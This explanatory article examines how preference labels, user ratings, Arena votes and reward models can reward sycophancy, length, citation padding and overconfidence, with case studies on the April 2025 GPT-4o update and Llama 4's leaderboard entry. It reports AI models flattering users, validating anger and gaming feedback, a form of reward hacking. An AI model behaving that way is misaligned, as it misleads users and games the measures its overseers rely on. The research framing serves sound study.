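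Weak optimisation increases agreement only if agreeing answers score higher on average, but strong optimisation can increase it even when they score lower, if a few of them have very high scores. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 6, so correcting answers have the higher average. If 20% of the starting model's answers agree, the share falls slightly to 19% under weak optimisation (β = 10) but rises to 43% under strong optimisation (β = 1). A developer who compared only average scores would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases. The rare high-scoring answers in this example resemble the persuasive ones that Sharma and colleagues found by searching through 4,096 samples.

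Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. For each such pair, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the annotators' split into a score gap, and the average of these gaps determines which group scores higher. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, suppose 60% of annotators choose the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% choose it in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The agreeing answers win 54% of all the comparisons, yet the average gap is about 0.09 in favour of the corrections. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula can match the annotators' choices. If it can't, the bias in the labels has to be large enough to outweigh the formula's errors.

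To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and correcting answers did on the rest.

The researchers also tested whether this average predicts the effect of optimisation. As N increased, best-of-N sampling chose more sycophantic answers on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher, and less sycophantic ones on the other prompts. This is roughly what one would expect from picking the highest-scoring answers, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers measured the scores on answers from a different model. The share of prompts where agreeing answers scored higher is more informative,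 because it could not be worked out from theory alone.

A possible remedy, based on the same mathematics, is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is β·log(m₁/m₀). In the example with a uniform gap of 0.41, this penalty is also 0.41, so it would cancel the gap and keep agreement at the starting 20%. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy could learn to evade the detector, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty changes the policy as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training.

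Their analysis assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and it doesn't show that preference labels are the main source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. But post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so this result doesn't show that the labels are the cause. Yao and colleagues also found another form of sycophancy with a different origin.

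### Paid labels and thumbs-up ratings

The crowdworkers who produced Anthropic's dataset compared two replies as part of their job, while a ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button chooses to rate a single reply. Developers can turn both kinds of judgement into a reward.

Paid annotators work from instructions, and their employer can check a sample of their labels. They may hurry or favour whatever they think the employer wants, but they usually don't care whether an answer flatters somebody else's belief. Users have no instructions and rate answers only when they feel like it. They may reward an answer for comforting them or for taking their side in an argument.

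The distinction between annotator labels and user ratings blurs when a paid annotator also writes the prompt, the situation that worried John Schulman. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, reasoning that the annotator may share the misconception in the prompt and will then prefer the answer that agrees with it because it looks correct. The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's helpfulness data wrote their own messages, so their labels may be closer to user ratings than the word "annotator" suggests. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture by having prompt writers and outsiders label the same pairs, which would be fairly cheap.

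A thumbs-up also rates a single answer without comparing it to another answer to the same question, so a model trained to predict ratings has to compare answers to different questions from different people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots for a commercial product, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The developers' models could therefore predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. They also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

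The timing of the ratings caused further problems. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, and the models learned to reward flattery. Although the predicted ratings had correlated well with the developers' ordinary reward model in a small study, the developers concluded that the predicted ratings were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and kept them only as an extra score for ranking finished answers.

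*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses the term "feedback gaming" for getting users to give good ratings without serving them better. It is a kind of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI added user ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the updated version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished by Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

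OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and describes user ratings as a normal part of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent data and changes to the use of memory. These changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

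OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted its rewards, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, while the reward from user ratings scores the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the correction wins by 0.22. If they make up 40%, the agreeing answer wins by 0.02. According to Shapira and colleagues, that small reversal could be enough to make training increase agreement instead of reducing it, even though neither reward has changed.

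The explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new reward. Its posts describe excessive support and flattery but include no measurement of whether the model gave more false answers. The incident is therefore better evidence that user ratings can reward agreement than that they reduce factual accuracy.

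### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's tests before release included automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, which generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with real users. The small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI says its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly to earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings in its A/B test were to be expected and were weak evidence that the answers were honest. The users in the test were new, but they made the same kind of judgement as in training, so the test was not an independent check.

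The most useful warning came from expert testers on OpenAI's staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update on the strength of good metrics despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

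OpenAI could have run a fairly simple test by comparing the old and new versions on evaluations that Sharma and colleagues had published in 2023. These included requests for feedback on a text that the user claims to like and prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The comparison might not have revealed everything that users disliked, since encouraging somebody's anger is different from accepting a wrong answer. But a large increase in sycophancy would have given the testers more specific evidence than a feeling.

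### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, OpenAI could have stopped the April update because of its testers' unease. The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and describe known limitations when it announces an update. Volunteers would try some new versions before general release.

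The company made these commitments within days of the incident, and the posts can't show how well it has kept them. The rule about qualitative evidence is probably the most important and the hardest to follow. Testers will often feel that something is slightly off, and a company can't delay every release for that reason. A sycophancy evaluation is easier to enforce because it gives a number, though it covers only the forms of sycophancy that somebody thought to include.

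OpenAI's plans for the reward itself are less reassuring. In its first post, the company said it was changing its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with answers that people enjoy at first and later regret, such as encouragement to quit a job in anger. It helps less with false beliefs that never cause the user trouble, since someone who leaves a conversation still convinced that the sun is yellow may be just as satisfied a year later.

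## Public votes: length, formatting and citations

OpenAI has not published the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update, but other user judgements are public. University researchers started the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) in 2023. Its visitors vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer, and AI companies advertise their places in the resulting ranking. Researchers have published many of its votes, along with votes from similar sites, so others can measure how strongly length, formatting and citations correlate with winning.

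### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. In its first three months, Arena collected about 53,000 votes on 22 models. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't simply train a model on the right answers, as it could with a fixed test.

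The ranking uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but gives each model a single score, its strength, instead of scoring each answer. The site fits the strengths to all the votes at once and counts a tie as half a win for each side. It then converts the strengths to the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. A model that beats another 60% of the time is about 70 points ahead.

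As with a reward model, nothing in this calculation depends on whether an answer was right.

### Style control

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, above models that many people in the field considered more capable. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes this partly to the model's distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and partly to its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing too many requests. Only the style counts as polish, because a user who gets a needless refusal has a good reason to vote for the other answer.

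That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the regression. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, who run a similar site for scientific questions, write out the extended formula. With s(A) and s(B) as the strengths of the two models, it is

P(A's answer preferred to B's) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γₖzₖ))).

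Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as their length or their number of headings, list items or bold passages. For length, the site divides the difference by the combined length, so answers of 300 and 200 words give 100/500, or 0.2. It then rescales the values so one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the difference between two answers.

Each coefficient γ measures how the odds of winning change when the difference in that feature grows by one unit and everything else in the formula stays the same. Zhao and colleagues report a length coefficient of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of the time. A coefficient of zero would mean length made no difference to the prediction, and a negative one would mean shorter answers tended to win.

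The length coefficient depends on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. A strong model that writes long answers doesn't raise the coefficient by itself, because the formula already includes each model's strength.

Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of about 70 points, and typically writes answers one unit longer. Length accounts for about 43 of those points, so the style-controlled ranking would put A only 27 points ahead, equivalent to winning 54% of the time. When Li and colleagues applied the correction to the real votes, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

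### The Llama 4 that Meta entered and the one it released

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put the model second overall. In the announcement, Meta attributed this score to an experimental chat version, which was different from the model that anyone could download. Meta explained in a note on its website that it had optimised the tested version for conversation.

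Within days, LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from model developers. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model optimised for human preference. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate allegation that it had trained its models on test questions.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that anyone could read the prompts, answers and votes. It also updated its policies to make evaluations fairer and easier to reproduce, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

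The ranks don't show how much of the 30-place gap came from polish, because the two versions were different models and the experimental one may also have been better at following a conversation. Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain a small part of the gap. The rest must come from better answers or from kinds of polish that the correction didn't measure. In its early analysis, LMArena pointed to style and tone as important factors.

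The released version also did poorly in a ranking by Zhao and colleagues, who remove formatting from all answers before anyone votes. In January 2026, it placed 37th of 38 models. Many of the models above it were newer, but several were older.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended style control to cover emojis and emotional tone, which they rated on five levels from very negative to very positive. They acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers. If so, the correction would remove some of the credit a cheerful model earned for better answers. A developer who trains on votes can still find other features that voters like and the formula doesn't include.

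### Citations that don't support the claim

Models with web search add citations to their answers. A citation lets readers check a claim, but readers who never open it may still take it as a sign of careful research. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on such answers in a separate section of the Chatbot Arena site. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the section had 11,650 users in 136 countries, who cast 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a specific fact. Most of the others asked for things like recommendations, explanations and analysis.

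The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, as in style control. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, so one extra unit of length corresponded to about 58 rating points, slightly more than the gap between the first and sixth models in the ranking. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 55%. The association with citations was strongest for requests for analysis. It was not significant for practical guidance such as debugging, perhaps because users could test the advice.

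Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether it mattered if the cited pages supported the answers' claims. They sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the web pages cited in the answers, more than 20,000 documents. They dropped conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, which left 780. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, matched each claim with the page cited for it, and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added the counts to the formula.

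Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. An extra unit of supporting citations would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 57.1%, and an extra unit of irrelevant ones to 56.8%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. A reward model that learned these weights would reward a policy almost as much for adding an irrelevant link as for finding a page that supports its claim, and irrelevant links are much easier to find.

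Voters may not be quite so indifferent. When the researchers inspected examples of citations labelled "irrelevant", they found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. A loosely related source can still be useful to a reader who wants to learn more. Experts checked some of Gemini's labels, but the researchers don't report how often the experts disagreed with them.

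Length may also explain part of the result. Longer answers contain more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind. The researchers' description suggests that they estimated the effects of length and citation quality in separate regressions. If so, the coefficients for both kinds of citation would include some of the effect of length, making them more alike. The 780 conversations may also have contained too few contradicting citations to reveal an effect, so the lack of one doesn't show that voters wouldn't mind a contradiction they noticed.

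Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational and call for controlled experiments. Models that cite more may also do better research, and voters may be rewarding the research rather than the citations. A version of Perplexity's Sonar Pro that read more search results had a win rate of 63.9%, compared with 57.6% for the version that read fewer.

A correlation can still cause problems in training, though. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, point out that a model can learn to rely on a feature whether or not it caused the preferences. If good research and long lists of citations usually appear together, a reward model may learn to give higher scores for the list itself. Optimising against that reward model can then train the policy to lengthen the list without doing the research.

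An independent check on the same models also gave a rather different ranking. Miroyan and colleagues tested ten of them on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, and all ten scored between 89% and 93%. A small OpenAI search model got 91.2% of the questions right but won only 29% of its Search Arena battles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right and won 67%. The accuracy scores are too close to rank the models reliably, so the votes must have depended on something other than accuracy on simple lookups. That could be polish or skill at the harder requests that made up most of Search Arena.

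### When researchers vote

Zhao and colleagues studied more specialised voters. In SciArena, 102 researchers asked questions about the scientific literature and compared two answers that included citations. Each researcher had at least two peer-reviewed publications and had completed an hour of training. They cast 20,832 votes.

The design removed some sources of polish before voting began. Both models received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and a language model removed formatting from their answers and put the citations in a common style. Voters were also fairly consistent: a second specialist from a similar field who judged the same pairs agreed with the first 82% of the time.

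To study citations, the researchers sampled 3,000 votes and used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify whether each cited passage supported the claim it was cited for. They combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena coefficient | SciArena coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
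| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant ones |

The researchers in SciArena favoured answers with supporting citations and penalised unsupporting ones. An answer with one extra unit of supporting citations would win about 54% of the time against an otherwise equal answer, compared with about 46% for one extra unit of unsupporting citations. The number of citations alone made almost no difference. The coefficients in the two columns are only roughly comparable in size, because a unit depends on how much the answers in each dataset differ, but the change of sign for unsupporting citations doesn't depend on the units.

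Hou and colleagues later reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes, leaving out ties and answers without citations. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with the Shannon index:

diversity = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

where each p is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source. An answer that cites a single paper ten times has a diversity of 0. One that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers three times each. The last answer has three times as many citations but no wider a range of sources.

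The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows effects to vary between groups. For example, a language model could be stronger on some kinds of question than others, and length could matter more in some subjects. They also accounted for length and how much content each answer had that the other lacked.

An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of an answer's sources was associated with a 1.8 percentage point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5 point lower chance. Length had no significant association with winning. The associations are small, and the one for diversity only just reached statistical significance. Hou and colleagues emphasise that they found correlations and can't say what caused the votes.

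They repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise compared answers to research questions. The annotators again favoured diversity (by 11.7 points) and fewer citations (by 6.5). They also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. But they preferred longer answers, by 21 points for each standard deviation of length. All the answers came from the same two models, so this preference may partly reflect other differences between those models. The result still suggests that experts can favour length even when they treat citations sensibly.

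Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. On the SciArena pairs, three of the four favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, although the human voters had shown no clear preference. In a further test on ResearchQA, the researchers altered one answer's reference list. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years reduced the models' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, even though the links then led to the wrong papers.

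### Why the two groups may have differed

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A specialist may already know a cited paper and notice, without opening it, that it is irrelevant to the claim. But expertise doesn't always have this effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes another site, confusingly called ScienceArena, where PhD students and faculty members vote on the work of AI research systems. These experts consistently preferred literature reviews with more citations, even when each reference was discussed only briefly, and reviews with fewer, better-explained references often lost. The paper calls this a "visual bias" but gives no coefficients. Some of the preference was surely reasonable, since a literature review with five references probably leaves things out.

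Access to the sources probably matters too, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the annotators in SciArena and ResearchQA could consult the cited papers and the public could presumably open the web pages cited in Search Arena. The two groups may have differed in how willing they were to look. A researcher planning to use a paper has a reason to check what it says, while somebody comparing laptops may stop reading once the recommendation seems plausible.

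The task also differed. In Search Arena, each model ran its own searches, so a longer list of sources could mean it had found more. In SciArena, both models worked from the same 30 passages, so extra citations mostly reflected a model's writing style. Voters who ignored the number of citations in SciArena might therefore have cared about it in Search Arena, where it was slightly more informative.

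Finally, some of the disagreement comes from how the regressions handled related variables. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one using votes from the same site. Answers with more citations usually cite more sources, so the coefficient for the number of citations reflects both effects unless the regression also includes source diversity. Zhao and colleagues' negative coefficient for unsupporting citations also combines irrelevant citations with contradictory ones, which Miroyan and colleagues analysed separately. Voters might have punished contradictions severely and cared little about irrelevant citations.

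Researchers could settle much of this by taking a single answer, randomly replacing some of its supporting citations with irrelevant ones, and showing both versions to members of the public and to specialists. Because the text would be unchanged, differences in length, content and search quality could not affect the comparison. Researchers could also record who opened the links.

### What voters know that others don't

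Miroyan and colleagues defend public votes because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted from it. An outside expert might prefer a thorough comparison of two laptops when the user only wanted to know which was lighter. In a small study, three experts judged 100 Search Arena comparisons and agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because an expert misunderstood the request, rather than because the voter made a mistake.

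Users also seem to adjust their preferences to the task. For requests for a specific fact, the coefficient for length was less than half its overall value. Users tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia but were more favourable to those that cited blogs and social media. When the researchers read some of the rejected answers, they found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or out of date for the question. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's recent coverage.

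Users sometimes prefer answers based on web search even when they can't see citations. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena twice, with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the one with search when they wanted a specific fact. They may have recognised more accurate answers, or simply liked the exact dates and figures that web searches tend to supply, which look convincing whether or not they are right.

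Good presentation also helps people use an answer. Someone repairing a bicycle can follow a numbered list more easily than a dense paragraph, and an answer with all the right facts in a confusing order may be no use to a beginner. A ranking that ignored these differences would be a poor guide to choosing an assistant.

Users know what they want to find out, which is a good reason to let them judge whether an answer is relevant and clear. It is a weaker reason to rely on them for facts, because it doesn't help them recognise the correct answer.

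### What style control can't correct

Style control can only adjust for features that someone has measured. Suppose one model answers "Yes, 91 is definitely prime" and another answers "No, 91 probably isn't prime". The two answers have the same number of words and no formatting, so every style difference z is essentially zero. If voters prefer the first answer for its confidence, the model that answered incorrectly gains as much as it would without style control.

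The correction can also take away credit that a model deserves. An answer may be longer because it includes an important exception or shows how to check the result. When voters choose it for that reason, the regression attributes part of the win to length. A model that regularly gives more complete answers will then lose points, as will a model that pads its answers. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases, because both are recorded as wins for a longer answer.

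Style control changes the models' scores but not the votes. If a developer trains a reward model on the same votes, every mistaken preference is still in the data unless the developer corrects for it separately.

Checking citations comes closer to checking correctness, but a citation that supports a claim shows only that the source makes the same claim. If a blog post says that 91 is prime, an answer that repeats the claim and cites the post is fully supported but wrong.

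Correctness can enter the formula only if somebody first checks the answers another way, for example against a known solution. One could then add a feature that is +1 when only A is correct, −1 when only B is correct and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient would measure how strongly voters favour the right answer when the measured kinds of polish are equal, and therefore how much polish it takes to outweigh correctness. If that coefficient were 0.5 and the one for length were 0.334, its value in Search Arena, a wrong answer two units longer than a right one would win about 54% of the time.

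## Hedged answers and admissions of ignorance

A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "probably", a word that style control does not account for. Readers can use a well-placed hedge to see which claims to check, so it can make a wrong answer less harmful. Crowdworkers scored cautious answers lowest, but those answers were also often less useful. Reward models are easier to test because researchers can add a hedge to an answer and leave the rest unchanged.

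### A penalty for "I think"

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions like "What is the capital of X?" with replies that used 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means the plain reply would be preferred 99.7% of the time.

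Zhou and colleagues then searched the four datasets behind this reward model for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. The researchers concluded that annotators were biased against uncertainty but not in favour of emphasis.

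Telling annotators to distrust the word "definitely" would therefore miss most of the problem, because readers assume confidence when a policy simply leaves out the hedge. In a separate experiment, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

The researchers report no adjustment for whether the texts in the datasets were correct. When they asked nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, annotators who cared only about correctness would have rejected more of them.

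The bias in the labels also looks too small to explain the scores. A 9% difference in how often annotators choose two kinds of text corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of less than 0.2, far below 5.89. Some of the discrepancy may come from the replies, which Zhou and colleagues describe as openings such as "I think it's". The reward model may therefore have had little to score apart from the hedge.

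### The same answer with a different confidence score

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) expressed confidence as numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They then attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to copies of the same answer.

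When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was the rejected one. Differences in quality can't explain this preference. When the chosen answer had a low score and the rejected answer had a high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without the scores.

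According to Leng and colleagues, preference datasets generally lack answers with explicit confidence scores. If so, these reward models were trained without labels showing how to rate a bad answer followed by a confidence score of 9. The researchers proposed two corrections, both named after PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

PPO-M supplies the missing comparisons. It makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of both answers in each pair, then trains the reward model further with the loss

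loss = −log P(chosen, high preferred to chosen, low) − log P(rejected, low preferred to rejected, high).

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the policy's answer, obtains a score r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the average is 0.4. An answer that scores 1.0 ends up with 1.48 if it came with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.52 if it came with 0.1. An answer that scores −0.2 ends up with −0.68 or 0.28, so a poor answer loses less when the policy admits doubt.

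The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Calibration error: ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C | Accuracy: ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.6 |
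| CommonsenseQA | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 10.5 |

Both methods reduced the error on every test with little change in accuracy. But on the mathematics questions, the model's stated confidence was still near 100%, although about nine in ten of its answers were wrong.

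Leng and colleagues also measured how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the same setting, PPO-M and PPO-C both scored between 0.49 and 0.61 across six tests. On SciQ, separation fell from 0.65 with ordinary PPO to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore probably came from lower confidence scores on right and wrong answers alike, which does little to help a user decide which answers to check.

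Another weakness of PPO-C is that its reward adjustment is linear in s, so the policy gets the highest expected reward by stating either 0 or 10. If right answers score as far above the average as wrong ones score below it, a policy that is right 60% of the time does best by stating 10, which means complete certainty.

Neither method checks answers against known correct ones. PPO-M assumes that the chosen answer deserves confidence, so if an annotator picked the wrong answer "Yes, 91 is prime", the reward model would learn to prefer that answer with a confidence rating of 9. PPO-C likewise depends on the score the reward model gives the answer.

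It is also unclear how general the original problem is. Leng and colleagues found that models trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence scores, while the same models before that training used more of the scale. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, cites a 2023 result from Tian and colleagues in which stated numerical confidence became better calibrated after RLHF.

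### The order a sound reward model should give

With known answers, researchers can say exactly what a reward model should prefer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers and compared them with "The answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should produce the order

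r(correct) ≥ r(hedged correct) ≥ r(hedged wrong) ≥ r(wrong).

In tests of five reward models on four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a plain wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). The worst cases were in mathematics. A Skywork model that led a public leaderboard of reward models chose the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer above the plain version of the same answer in only 0.7% of cases.

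Accuracy fell least, by 9.4 points, for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but that model had little accuracy to lose, since it chose plain correct answers over wrong ones only about half the time. With complete answers, it preferred the plain version of a wrong answer to the hedged version in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the questions. It was therefore biased against hedges, but much less than the 2024 scores imply.

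### Removing the hedge from the score

Fein and colleagues also found a way to weaken the bias without retraining. A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer converts that list into a score. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and rescaled the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that component from each new answer before scoring it:

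new h = h − α(p·h)p.

The product p·h measures how far the list points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α at 1, the average accuracy penalty for a hedge fell nearly to zero, to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%.

Removing the penalty on hedging did not make the models rank answers correctly, however. Before the correction, most of the models almost always scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one on questions they could answer. Afterwards they did so in only 56% to 77% of cases, so the needlessly hedged answer often scored higher. Hedged wrong answers scored above plain wrong ones in 44% to 83% of cases, whereas a sound reward model would score them higher every time. The corrected scores still carried some useful information, because they generally favoured the plain version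 more strongly on questions where the model could identify the right answer.

A version of the method for confidence labels ("low", "medium" or "high") was sensitive to α. For one Skywork model, the correlation between the label it preferred and the correctness of its choice rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when α was 1 but fell to almost zero when α was 1.5. For the Allen Institute's model, an α of 1 reduced the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10, while an α of 0.5 raised it to 0.33. Developers would need answers of known correctness to find a good setting for each reward model.

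Fein and colleagues used only questions with checkable answers and did not train a policy against the corrected scores. The correction could work less well in training than in their tests, because training can lead a policy to use hedges worded differently from the one used to find p.

### Which comparisons are missing

Fein and colleagues tested uncertain answers but not refusals to guess. Assistants have rarely refused to guess unless prompted to. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

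A preference dataset that taught when to hedge and when to abstain would need at least these comparisons:

| Comparison | Better answer | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" against a confident error | "I don't know" | The policy learns to bluff |
| "I don't know" against a correct answer | The correct answer | The policy may stop answering |
| A wrong answer with and without a hedge | The hedged version | The policy drops its warnings |
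| A correct answer with and without a hedge | Depends on how reliable the model is | The policy hedges too much or too little |

The hardest comparison to label is between a hedged and a plain version of the same correct answer. A hedge is justified when the model is often wrong on questions of that kind, but an annotator can't tell this from a single answer. If a model gets such questions right 60% of the time, "I think" is honest even when its answer is correct. An annotator who knows the solution will still prefer the plain version.

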